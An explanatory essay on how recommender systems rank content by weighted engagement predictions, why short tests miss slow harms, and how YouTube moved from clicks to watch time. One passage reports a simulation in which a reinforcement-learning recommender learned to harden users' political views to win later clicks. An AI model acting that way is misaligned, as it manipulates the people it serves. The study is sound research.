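# How short-term commercial incentives shape what recommender systems optimise, and why industry fixes come late

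## How a recommender system ranks, and what it is trained to raise

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs or products, for each user. Social media feeds, video sites, streaming services, news apps and online shops all depend on one. The first recommender systems date from the mid-1990s, when readers of Usenet, then the internet's main discussion forum, could no longer keep up with the volume of messages. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop the non-profit held for researchers and platform staff, describes how the information these systems use has changed. GroupLens, one of the first, asked readers to rate each message with a single keystroke and used the ratings of similar readers to predict the rest. Netflix later did much the same with star ratings. But most people would not stop to rate things, so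 designers turned to what users did anyway: which headlines they clicked, what they bought, and in time what they commented on, shared and watched.

Engineers call such recorded behaviour *engagement*. Most large platforms now rank mainly by predicted engagement, because it is quick to measure and closely tied to revenue. Critics blame this for compulsive use, radicalisation and political polarisation, and companies have changed their rankings many times in response. To judge the criticism or the changes, readers need some knowledge of what these systems compute and where people's choices affect them.

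### From a pool of items to a screen

Meta says it has to rank tens of billions of pieces of content for nearly 3 billion people. A recommender system can't score every item for every person in the moment before a feed loads, so it works in steps. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), written by a group that includes staff of Meta, Google and Spotify, describes a simplified design that many commercial systems share.

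Before ranking starts, moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user arrives, a fast, rough search narrows a pool of perhaps billions of items to a few hundred to a few thousand candidates that might suit that person at that moment. X (formerly Twitter), for instance, draws candidates both from accounts the user follows and from a worldwide pool of posts. If there are thousands of candidates, a company may thin them in stages. On Instagram's Explore page, according to Meta (2023), a lightweight model first narrows down thousands of items, and a heavier, more precise model ranks those that remain.

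To rank posts, a recommender system uses machine-learned models to estimate the probability that a user will click on, like, comment on, reshare or keep watching each candidate, or ask to see fewer like it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that the models draw on how similar users reacted to similar posts. Past behaviour is the best evidence of similarity because there is so much of it. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half of what appears, leaves a record of over half a million videos. Even so, Narayanan estimates that users engage with less than 1 per cent of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5 per cent on TikTok. The predictions are poor for any one person and post but much better across millions of people, where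 small differences in probability decide which posts spread.

A formula then combines the predictions into a ranking score, which the system uses to order the items. Scoring items one at a time could fill the screen with posts from a single account, so a further pass filters and rearranges the list as a whole. The app displays the result and logs what the user does with it. Meta, for example, treats stopping a recommended video after a few seconds as a sign of disinterest, and also records presses of its "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons.

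Engineers retrain the models on these logs, so the system's past rankings influence what it learns next. The logs record reactions only to items the system showed, and people pay more attention to items at the top, so a post may collect likes because of its position. Engineers try to correct for this, and some platforms, TikTok more than most, mix in unfamiliar material to find out whether the user has interests that the logs don't yet show.

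"The algorithm" is a large collection of programs. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) describes a central register that the company built for Instagram's models when it had so many that it was hard to hold them all to a minimum standard. But most of the choices that matter for the argument about engagement are made in one short calculation.

### The ranking score

In its general form the score is a weighted sum:

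score(user, item) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | user, item)

Here *a* stands for each action the company tracks, P(a | user, item) is the predicted probability that the user will take that action on the item, and wₐ is the weight the company gives to that action. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, reports that the core of a ranking algorithm is typically a sum of this kind, though the full version often has hundreds of extra terms and adjustments. Weights can be negative. The formula in *Instagram Explore*, an engineering write-up, adds weighted probabilities of a click and a like, and subtracts a weighted probability that the user will choose "see less". Platforms have kept using the sum as prediction has improved. When X published the code of its main feed in January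 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026), the predictions came from a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, but X's notes still describe the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

An invented example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose post A is a photograph of a friend's new baby and post B is a complaint about a new cycle lane. The models make these predictions for one user:

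| | P(like) | P(comment) | P(reshare) | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 1, 15, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.115 | 0.40 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With equal weights, post A, about the baby, ranks first. If a comment counts for 15 likes and a reshare for 30, post A scores 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.40 and post B, about the cycle lane, scores 0.04 + 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.94, so post B ranks first. Only the weights differ between the two columns; the user, the posts and the predictions are the same. A much smaller change in the weights can also reverse the order. If likes and reshares both keep a weight of 1, B overtakes A once a comment is worth more than about 1.8 likes. According to Narayanan, Facebook once weighted a reshare at 30 times a like.

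The company can also subtract a penalty, such as 80 times the probability that the user will press "see less". If that probability is 0.001 for post A, about the baby, and 0.01 for post B, about the cycle lane, post A's score falls to 0.32 and post B's to 0.14, so post A ranks first again.

Somebody has to choose these weights, and the choice is a value judgement about what an argument is worth compared with a photograph. Companies would like to find the weights that maximise long-term retention, meaning the share of users still using the product after a given time, but Cunningham and colleagues found no agreed way to do so. Testing weights would take so many large, long experiments that a platform can explore only a few of the possible combinations. Records of past behaviour are more plentiful, but users differ in ways the records don't capture, which distorts the estimates. Even if a company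 found the best weights for retention, whether retention is the right aim would remain an open question.

### Prediction, weighting and the decision to launch

People who say that a platform "maximises engagement" may be talking about its predictions, its weights or the figures managers use to decide whether to release a change. These are often confused, and the example helps to separate them.

The models that produced the 0.04 for a comment on the cycle lane post are trained only to predict accurately. If 4 per cent of such users do comment, the prediction is right, and improving it further would not make the post more or less worth reading. The weight of 15 reflects a separate decision about how much a comment should count. An engineer who wants to raise it to 20 will normally have to run an A/B test, an experiment that shows two versions of the product to randomly chosen groups and compares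 the results. Because chance alone decides who sees which version, a difference between the groups that is too large to be explained by chance must come from the change.

In Cunningham and colleagues' scheme, such a launch test typically lasts one to two weeks and compares clicks, views and measures of quality. Teams also work towards goals over six to twelve months, and check their progress against a holdout group of users who don't get the new features. The highest-level measures cover the whole company, such as revenue and the number of daily users.

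A company can add a term for a worthy goal to its ranking score and still release only the versions that don't reduce daily users. It can also keep engagement predictions in the score while refusing any change that lowers quality. Stray, Halevy and colleagues describe how this might work for a news recommender whose designers want more political diversity. If a test shows more diversity but less engagement, staff negotiate over whether the gain is worth the loss, which an outsider can't see from the published formula. If they choose diversity, the team sets a "guardrail", a limit on how far later changes may reduce it, because other teams could otherwise undo the improvement without noticing.

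A/B tests can miss harms even when a platform wants to find them. They can show that users who got one version of a ranking opened the app less often the next day, but they detect slow changes badly, because platforms seldom run a test for six months and make many other changes in that time. They also cannot detect harms that fall on everyone. If a ranking change damaged public debate, Narayanan argues, it would damage it for the comparison group too, and for people who never use the platform. The difference between the groups could then be zero, however large the harm and however long the test.

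### Why engagement is a stand-in, and how stand-ins fail

A company may want advertising revenue, users who return next year, or a good reputation. A recommender system can't use these goals directly to decide immediately whether to rank a post about a baby above one about a cycle lane, because nobody can trace next year's loyalty back to one post. It can use engagement, because users either react to an item within seconds or don't. Engagement is a proxy measure, something easy to measure that stands in for something valued but hard to measure. Stray, Halevy and colleagues likewise define engagement as behaviours in ordinary use that people think correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else.

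As Partnership on AI points out, nobody uses a recommender system that produces no engagement. This holds whether the money comes from advertisements, subscriptions or donations. Engagement dominates recommendations even at the BBC, so the profit motive cannot fully explain its dominance.

Dwell time, the time a user spends on an item, is also an uneven proxy for satisfaction. Older people may read more slowly, and a system that treats long reading as satisfaction will then overrate how pleased they are. Hildebrandt (2022), in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, argues more broadly that no proxy will ever match what it stands for, so the useful question is who gains from the choice of one. A "relevant" recommendation may be relevant to the reader, to the advertiser who pays or to the platform that takes a share. Her argument is conceptual, and she rejects the demand for data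 to prove it. It gives a reason to look at incentives but does not establish how much they affect any particular ranking.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure used as a target stops measuring well. When test scores decide who moves up at school, for example, teachers start teaching to the test. In a recommender system this can happen in two ways. The first is through selection alone. Suppose the predicted clicks for an article reflect its worth to the reader plus some error, which may be high or low. The top ten out of thousands will then include more than their share of articles whose error was high. This problem gets worse as selection gets stricter, even if nobody tries to game the system. The second is that writers and publishers notice what ranks highly and produce more of it. One result is clickbait, which Partnership on AI says "lives entirely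 in the difference between user value and user clicks". Early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as a sign that the reader valued the article, and publishers learned to write headlines that drew clicks for articles that disappointed.

Clickbait is a much easier problem than the gap between what people do in the moment and what they endorse on reflection, because readers feel cheated as soon as they open the page. Many people say they watch more television than they think they should. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the rules allow, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content" (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues).

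What a recommender system promotes depends partly on which behaviour it counts. People decide to follow an account or write a long comment, but they can pause over a post while scrolling without deciding anything. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* warns that ranking by such pauses promotes material people cannot help staring at, even if they would never share it. Yet passive signals are the most abundant, which pushes systems towards relying on them. Narayanan gives the example of a TikTok user who swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu vaccination and lingers on an angry video that she enjoys at the time. She later regrets watching the video, but the log shows only that she lingered on it.

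Behaviour and considered judgement are both evidence of what users want, and a system built almost wholly on behaviour cannot detect when the two differ. Engineers object that it is not their place to say what users ought to want. Narayanan imagines someone proposing that a feed show work-related posts during office hours, and an engineer answering that perhaps people secretly want to goof off at work, in which case the algorithm should let them. Reflective answers also have faults, since people tell surveys what sounds respectable and the wording of a question can shift the result. But the objection assumes that behaviour shows what a person wants, which is the point in dispute. Habit, lack of information and low expectations all shape what people click on.

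### The repair cycle

Companies know that their proxies fail, and they usually fix them in a similar way. In *What are you optimizing for?* (2020), Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell studied cases where firms had changed recommenders to serve aims such as diversity, well-being and accuracy, and found a common three-step pattern.

They call the first step identification. Designers notice a bad outcome and name it. For example, users keep opening videos that turn out to be something else, and someone writes a definition of "clickbait". The second step is operationalisation, in which the team develops a procedure for finding instances of the problem. This is usually a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, which engineers train on examples labelled by paid workers or on users' own reports. The last step is adjustment. Engineers may add the new measure to what the models learn to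 predict, track it as a headline figure and favour launches that improve it, or move items up and down the list directly.

Platforms changed how they dealt with clickbait more than once. Yahoo and Facebook began to use dwell time as a ranking signal, reasoning that a disappointed reader leaves quickly, and Facebook also compared how often people clicked a post with how often they shared it. These hand-made measures could not capture even the fairly simple idea of clickbait. Facebook, the news app Flipboard and others then trained classifiers on headlines that people had labelled, which was more effective, according to the 2020 paper.

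Stray and colleagues grant that the routine has worked for a variety of problems, but object that it is "fundamentally reactive". Companies take up problems one at a time, often after they have become widespread, and each round of user research, measurement and training takes months if not years. Designers attend to the problems they can see, which favours whatever troubles them and their friends. Worst, in their view, is a repair that causes a new problem which is harder to measure than the old one. A platform that stops optimising for clicks and starts optimising for time spent in the app may reduce clickbait and increase addiction. They offer this as a possibility, without data showing that it happened. The logic is still sound, because users who feel cheated by clickbait leave and complain, which a company can see as a loss in its figures, while heavy use by people who cannot put the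 app down looks like success.

Some delay is unavoidable because no one can label examples of a problem before someone notices it. But a company can look for possible problems before it makes a change, and the model procedure that Stray, Halevy and colleagues set out two years later begins with research into unintended consequences. They add that the procedure does not represent any particular company's practice, and that firms publish little about how they do this work.

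The 2020 paper's remedies include involving users in the design and asking them to judge their use in retrospect. An app might show people a summary of the past month's recommendations, give them time to think, and ask how well the recommendations matched their goals. People in the industry call a version of this "the regret test". The paper also notes that the recommenders with the most troubling side effects often have passive designs, such as autoplay and endless scrolling. A later version of *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) keeps the account of the cycle and names two authors whose employer had withheld their names from earlier versions. It adds that many of the problems ease when users make more of the decisions or say more clearly what they want, as they do in a search engine or an online shop.

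Addiction, radicalisation and polarisation are second-order effects. No company writes them into a ranking score, and if ranking contributes to them, it does so through what many people see and do over months or years. Addiction here means compulsive use, in which a person keeps returning to a product despite wanting to stop or despite harm to their sleep, work or relationships. Radicalisation means that a small number of people move away from mainstream norms towards extreme views, in some cases as far as violence. Polarisation means that political divisions harden across a whole population, either over policy or as affective polarisation, which is dislike of people who support the other side.

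## Why the commercial measure is a short-term one

Most decisions about ranking rest on figures that a company collects in a fortnight, and harms that build up over months or years barely show in them. The people who make those decisions know the problem well. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on after a day of discussion. They accepted that platforms care most about long-term business results but can't run ordinary experiments for long enough to observe them. Platforms therefore run short experiments and extrapolate.

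### Where the short horizon comes from

Advertising is the most direct reason the commercial measure is short-term. An ad-funded service's revenue is roughly the hours people spend on it, times the ads they see per hour, times the price of an ad, so an extra hour of use brings in money the same day. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, describe the ads as an implicit price for free content. A company can show more ads per hour, but people may then use the service less. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues at LinkedIn (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, call engagement and revenue "two critical, yet often conflicting objectives". A ranking that keeps people on the service longer eases this conflict, because the company can show more ads in total without showing more per hour.

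The tests are also short. A platform with more than 10 million monthly users runs from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues, and a typical one lasts between three days and three months. A social media company can sometimes read a result within a week, whereas a travel site has to wait for people to book. Companies have reasons to keep tests short. While a test runs, engineers must maintain two versions of the product, some users go without an improvement, and other teams want the same users for their own tests. Goli and colleagues also cite pressure for quick results.

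Tests often end before the full effects appear. On social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect follows an exponential curve, a two-week test captures little more than a quarter of it. Short tests also over-represent heavy users, because someone who opens the app once a month may not open it during the test. Narayanan argues that a test of any length also misses harm to people who never use the app.

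Team goals cover six to twelve months, which is longer than the tests but still short. Platforms usually check even their long-term results every quarter or every year, and the standard problem that Sigerson and colleagues discuss is how to predict daily users six months ahead from seven days of clicks, likes and comments. A political division that hardens over three years develops too slowly for any of these periods to capture. Teams can also game their targets. One workshop participant imagined a team that notices that engagement on day 7 correlates with engagement on day 60, and starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. This raises engagement on day 7, but that figure no longer predicts engagement on day 60.

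The effect of competition is harder to document, because no company can run an experiment that randomly varies its competitors. TikTok and YouTube compete for the same evenings, and a company that makes its feed less absorbing to do better next year may lose users this month to a rival that doesn't. On a social app, those losses can lead to more, since the app is worth less to each person when fewer of their friends use it. But rivals also give annoyed users somewhere to go, so a company that treats users badly can lose them. Competition can therefore shorten a company's horizon if users leave because they are bored, or lengthen it if they leave because they are fed up.

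A subscription service without ads earns the same from a member who watches fifty hours a month as from one who watches five, so it has no reason to want more hours for their own sake. But it needs members to renew, and what they watch is its best early evidence of whether they will. It also faces the same competition for their time, and the same limits on testing, as a service funded by ads. Where members decide every 30 days whether to keep paying, a two-week test ends before many of them have had to choose.

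### A change that pays for seven months

To see how these pressures combine, suppose a company adds more ads to its feed. Revenue per visit immediately rises by 2 per cent, but some people find the app slightly more tiresome, and visits fall by 0.25 per cent each month. Without the change, both figures would have stayed at their starting value of 100.

| End of month | Revenue per visit | Visits | Total revenue |
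|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 99.75 | 101.7 |
| 3 | 102 | 99.25 | 101.2 |
| 7 | 102 | 98.26 | 100.2 |
| 8 | 102 | 98.02 | 99.98 |
| 12 | 102 | 97.04 | 99.0 |

A one-month test shows a gain of about 1.7 per cent, and the company launches the change. Visits also fall by a quarter of one per cent during the test, but a difference that small is hard to tell from chance unless the test is very large. In month eight the change begins to lose money, and by the end of the year monthly revenue is 1 per cent lower than it would have been without it.

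Annual targets may not reveal this. Over the first year, the company still takes in about 0.4 per cent more than it would have without the change, because the early gains outweigh the later losses. The accumulated gain disappears only in month 15. A manager responsible for a year's revenue could therefore call the launch a success while the business is shrinking.

The commercial case for keeping the ads depends on whether visits continue to fall. If visits dropped by 1.5 per cent over six months and then stopped falling, revenue would stay about 0.5 per cent higher permanently, and the company would be right to keep the ads.

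Most of the specialists at the workshop thought that early gains rarely turn into later losses. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix in which the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. Microsoft's researchers could not find one experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. These findings are evidence against the idea that short tests are generally misleading, but weaker evidence about slow harms. The invented change above would count as a match in the Netflix analysis, since it still looks profitable at two months. Companies also stop bad experiments early and keep long ones for their most important changes, and the workshop participants described systematic public evidence as scarce.

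Reversals cluster in certain areas, including changes to the quality or relevance of content, which ranking determines. Microsoft once deliberately made Bing's search results worse for some users. Those users put more effort into refining their searches to finish the same task, which would look like an improvement on a crude count of activity. Over time, they lost confidence in Bing and came back less often. Similarly, when games charge players very aggressively, revenue rises at first and then falls as players leave.

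### Long experiments at Google, Pandora and Facebook

Companies can find such losses when they look for them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes research at Google on whether people learn to ignore the ads beside search results, a habit known as ad blindness. Running an A/B test for longer was not enough to answer the question. More ads directly bring more clicks, and this effect varies with the season and with other changes to the system, obscuring the slower change in people's habits.

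Their solution was to treat one group differently for about three months, then show both groups identical ads. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what they had learned earlier. This design produces no result until the end, so the researchers added a second experiment that gave the new treatment to a fresh random sample of browsers each day. These newcomers and the long-exposed group saw the same kind of ads on the same day and differed only in their history, so the researchers could compare them to track habits as they changed. Across ten changes to the number or ranking of ads, people's willingness to click drifted up or down towards a new level, depending on the quality of the ads they had been seeing.

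Google acted on this in 2011 by changing the auction that decides which ads appear, giving more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues, all three of whom worked in Google's search advertising group, say that both users and the business benefited, but they give no figure for the business gain in their summary. They conclude that "more ads equals more money" might hold in a short test but is misguided in the long run.

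Goli and colleagues describe an experiment at Pandora, an American internet radio service, that is more informative about the size of the effect. Between June 2014 and April 2016, Pandora assigned nine groups, each with about 1.8 million listeners, to audio ad schedules that differed in the number of breaks per hour and ads per break. A control group of 18 million kept the existing schedule. Advertisers didn't fill every slot, so the nine groups heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour, compared with 3.6 in the control group.

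One extra ad per hour reduced Pandora listening in the experiment's final month by about 2.1 per cent. Most of the drop came from people who listened on fewer days or stopped using the service altogether, and 18 per cent came from people listening less on the days they tuned in. A company that measured only how long people listened on those days would have missed most of the drop. A 1 per cent increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02 per cent early in the experiment and by 0.07 per cent at the end. The effect took 12 to 15 months to settle, so a test of a month or two would have understated it by a factor of three.

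But the long-run effect was still small. The group with the most ads heard 38 per cent more per hour than the control group and listened for about 3 per cent fewer hours, so it heard roughly a third more ads in total. If advertisers had paid the same for each ad, the heavier schedule would have earned Pandora more even after 21 months. It also led some listeners to buy the ad-free version at $4.99 a month. This suggests that even an excellent long experiment can show a company that annoying its users is profitable. That inference is drawn from the researchers' figures and is not their own conclusion, because they had agreed with Pandora's management not to discuss what the company should do.

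*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later test on more than seven million Pandora users, in which subscriptions settled in less than six months but listening took more than a year to settle. The extra subscribers therefore show up well before the full loss of listening. According to Goli and colleagues' summary of the research, Pandora could raise its subscription profits without losing advertising profit by giving different people different numbers of ads, though possibly at the listeners' expense.

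Sigerson and colleagues report Facebook's best-known case, an experiment of more than a year in which the company sent users only relevant notifications. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. A company that judged the change on its first weeks would have dropped it.

Instagram, which has the same owner, has since cut notifications too. Meta (2022) said it sent substantially fewer, with no decline in engagement, by targeting those that changed what a person did instead of those the person was likely to click. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) described another cut in daily volume, made by reducing repetition, and a rise in the share of notifications that people clicked. These are a company's accounts of its own successes, but they fit the Google result. When an annoyance makes users less attentive,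 the company can measure the loss and has a reason to stop.

### When engagement rises and the user gains nothing

All these experiments measured effects on the company's own figures, which are separate from users' considered views of how they have spent their time. A company can misjudge those views even with the best intentions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show this with a model of a platform that ignores profit and tries only to make its users happy, but can observe only what they do.

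Kleinberg and his co-authors begin with the example of a party guest who eats nearly all the crisps in a bowl. The host takes this as a sign of enjoyment and refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away. Their model therefore divides a person into an impulsive part that reaches for the next item and a reflective part that decides whether the whole visit is worth it. They treat the reflective part's judgement as what the person really wants.

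Suppose each item in a feed is worth *v* on average to the reflective part, and the time it takes could have been spent on something else worth *W*. After each item there is a probability *q* that the person still wants more. She therefore enjoys an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items before she has had enough. But each item also has a probability *p* of triggering the impulse to carry on regardless, a quality the model calls moreishness. This keeps her there for an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) further items, each of which costs her *W* and gives her nothing. If she visits at all, the averages are:

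session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Moreishness lengthens the session and reduces the benefit. A longer span of real interest, by contrast, raises both, provided that *v* exceeds *W*. Here are some invented numbers, with *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1:

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9/10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 9/10 | 4/5 | 14 | 1 |
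| As moreish as she will tolerate | 9/10 | 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| More interesting | 14/15 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

The last two feeds produce sessions of the same length, but one leaves the user exactly as well off as if she had stayed away, while the other is worth 50% more to her than the original. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell them apart. If it keeps increasing the feed's moreishness, engagement rises steadily until her net benefit turns negative, and then she quits altogether. The model thus reproduces the familiar case of a heavy user who suddenly deletes her account.

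In a more realistic version of the model, moreish content may also be more enjoyable. Increasing its moreishness can then help the user up to a point, after which engagement keeps rising while her benefit falls. The setting that maximises engagement still leaves her with zero benefit.

If the argument is right, removing advertising would not be enough. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a well-meaning outsider who built a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed would make the same mistake if the plug-in learned only from behaviour. The model cannot show how common the problem is, and they note that some content is more like salad, which a host can safely keep serving. They also assume that the user can predict how a visit will turn out, including what she will do on impulse, and stays away if it isn't worth it. Many people who struggle to put down their phones would not recognise this foresight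 in themselves.

### Apps that their own users would pay to remove

The model treats the value of not using a platform as fixed, but on a social platform that value depends on who else uses it. If everyone else on a campus uses Instagram, a student without it misses invitations and jokes, so she may join for that reason alone. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this idea with more than 1,000 American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025).

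They first asked how much money a student would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else carried on. The answers had consequences. The researchers would draw a sum at random and offer it to some students, who could receive it only if they had said they would accept that much, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. Students were then asked to name a price for leaving when the other participants at their university were also being asked to leave. Finally, the researchers asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants on their campus to deactivate the app together, themselves included. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give these averages:

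| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User leaves alone | must receive $55 | must receive $47 |
| User leaves, others asked to leave too | must receive $39 | must receive $37 |
| Everyone leaves, current users' view | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| Everyone leaves, non-users included | would pay $43 | would pay $9 |

TikTok and Instagram both look valuable under the usual method, which asks people what an app is worth to them while others keep using it. But the average user would pay to remove them from the whole campus. Among students who did not use TikTok, 83 per cent would pay something to remove it, which is direct evidence that the app makes non-users worse off. The researchers also asked people who wished their whole network could drop an app why they kept using it. The most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 40 per cent of these TikTok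 users and 76 per cent of these Instagram users. Only 5 per cent of respondents preferred a world without the maps app that the researchers included for comparison.

The evidence that users value these apps negatively on average is stronger than the evidence for how negatively. The average Instagram user would pay $6 to remove the app, but only 46 per cent of users put a negative value on it. For TikTok, 60 per cent put a negative value on the app, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. The researchers report that individuals' valuations and stated preferences were still highly correlated. Students are also heavy users who live close together, and people elsewhere may feel less pressure to join.

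Bursztyn and colleagues favour restricting design features that increase the fear of being left out, even where platforms compete. A new competitor doesn't remove the pressure to stay on an app that people's friends still use.

### Whether retention settles the matter

A company might reply that this is an argument only against counting clicks and minutes, and that aiming for retention would align its interests with its users', because people don't keep coming back for years to something that makes them miserable. This argument has considerable merit. Retention penalises clickbait and excessive ads, and the Google and Facebook experiments show companies treating their users better in order to keep them.

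A company can retain users who benefit little from its service, however. In Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model, a user returns whenever her net benefit is zero or better, so the company can keep her while taking away nearly all of that benefit. TikTok had still retained the students who would have paid to be rid of it. Habit also keeps people coming back. Goli and colleagues suggest habit as one reason Pandora's listeners adjusted so slowly, and the same slowness can keep someone on an app after she has stopped enjoying it.

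The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) therefore ties user value to people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences. It treats widespread regret, or reports of lost self-control, as signs that a platform is failing its users. Its preferred evidence is the preferences people state through settings and controls, followed by the accounts they choose to follow, surveys, or predictions from surveys. Only a fraction of users use the controls, and surveys reach few people, so a platform would still have to extrapolate. Even a perfect measure of this kind would cover only users, so it would miss the harm to the students without TikTok.

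Aiming at the distant future may create another problem, because one way to satisfy people's preferences is to change them. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) examine this risk in systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to get as much engagement as possible over a series of steps. They call a system's behaviour "user tampering" when it shifts a person's opinions because the shift will make later recommendations more successful.

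In their simulation, a recommender offers 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There are five kinds of simulated user. The "strong left" user, for instance, starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the others. The researchers built in a rule, loosely based on studies of social media, that seeing articles from the opposing side makes people keener on articles from their own side.

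The recommender learned to exploit this rule with every kind of user except centrists. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their leanings. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. This hardened their views, so they clicked more when it returned to the left-wing source. A recommender that aimed only for the next click would have had no incentive to show them those right-wing articles.

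The simulation shows that ordinary learning methods can discover such a strategy when one exists, but not that any platform's software has done so. The result also depends on a rule the researchers supplied. Kasirzadeh and Evans say their model of polarisation is greatly simplified, and they distinguish between a system that could learn to tamper and one that does. They also note that Facebook and other large platforms have begun using reinforcement learning in recommendation.

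In the simulation, engagement drops and later rises, as it did when Facebook sent fewer notifications. The notification change presumably left people better off, whereas the simulated recommender only made its users easier to please. A company that ran a long test but recorded only engagement could not distinguish the two.

One proposed safeguard is to model a person's preferences at the start and reward the system for matching those, so that changing them earns no extra reward. Carroll and colleagues, whose research Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss, also alter the system's objective to discourage it from shifting opinions. But people also change their minds for their own reasons. If someone took up politics, the feed would keep choosing articles to match her old interests unless its designers could separate the changes she made herself from those the feed had caused. Kasirzadeh and Evans think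 Carroll's group has made progress on this problem but regard it as unsolved.

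## YouTube: from clicks to watch time to satisfaction

YouTube has changed what its recommender system optimises several times since 2011, usually to fix a fault in the previous measure. It has explained most of these changes in public, so its posts and its engineers' papers document more than a decade of this repair cycle at one company, although they give the company's own version of events.

### From clicks to watch time

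When YouTube began building recommendations in 2008, its homepage showed everyone much the same popular videos, and most viewing started from a search or a link on another site. YouTube later personalised its recommendations, choosing them largely by clicks. *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), by Cristos Goodrow, the company's vice-president of engineering, illustrates the problem with this method using a viewer who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match. The viewer clicks on a promising thumbnail and finds a fan talking about the match in his bedroom, then follows the next recommendation and finds another fan. The viewer may click on five videos before seeing any tennis, and a system that counts clicks would treat all five as successes.

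In September 2011 Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders to propose that, other things being equal, the company should aim to increase watch time. *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* quotes the email from John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*. Six months later, in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), YouTube compared ranking by clicks to recommending a television show because many people had briefly flipped past it. It said that from the following week, time watched would count for more than clicks. Later that year YouTube made the same change to its search ranking.

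Views fell by 20 per cent at once when YouTube began optimising for watch time instead of clicks, and the company kept the change. That took some nerve, but YouTube didn't have to choose between viewers and revenue, because clickbait was bad for both viewers and advertising. In a 2012 post to creators, YouTube said that total viewing time had risen immediately and that more watching meant more opportunities to earn money.

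According to the same post, YouTube was now optimising for a video's contribution to a longer viewing session, including whatever the person watched next. Some creators had started making shorter videos so that more people would reach the end. YouTube told them this wouldn't help, because completion rate was not the target.

### A billion hours a day

In the autumn of 2012 YouTube's managers made watch time a company-wide goal. They wanted people to watch a billion hours a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the 2012 figure and roughly a fifth of all the time people spent watching television. To reach that target, viewing would have to grow by about 78 per cent a year. Amir Efrati reported in The Information that managers told employees the target would matter more than any other measure, including revenue, and would guide every major decision.

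YouTube met its goal of a billion hours of watch time a day during 2016. It announced this in *You know what's cool?* (2017), where it described watch time as a better way to understand whether a viewer "really enjoyed" a video.

Ranking the watch-time target above revenue probably did little to free YouTube from commercial pressure, because advertising funded the site and the two goals would seldom have conflicted for long. The target was more likely to conflict with proposals that improved what people watched but reduced how long they watched. Between 2012 and 2016, anyone making such a proposal had to argue for lowering the company's most important metric.

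Like other measures of time spent, watch time doesn't measure whether people regret how they spent it. Goodrow says he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. According to *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019), some employees and outside critics complained that ranking by watch time favoured videos that were bizarre or offensive.

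### How the 2016 model learned to predict minutes

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how YouTube built watch time into its ranking model. YouTube trained the model with weighted logistic regression, a small change to a standard technique.

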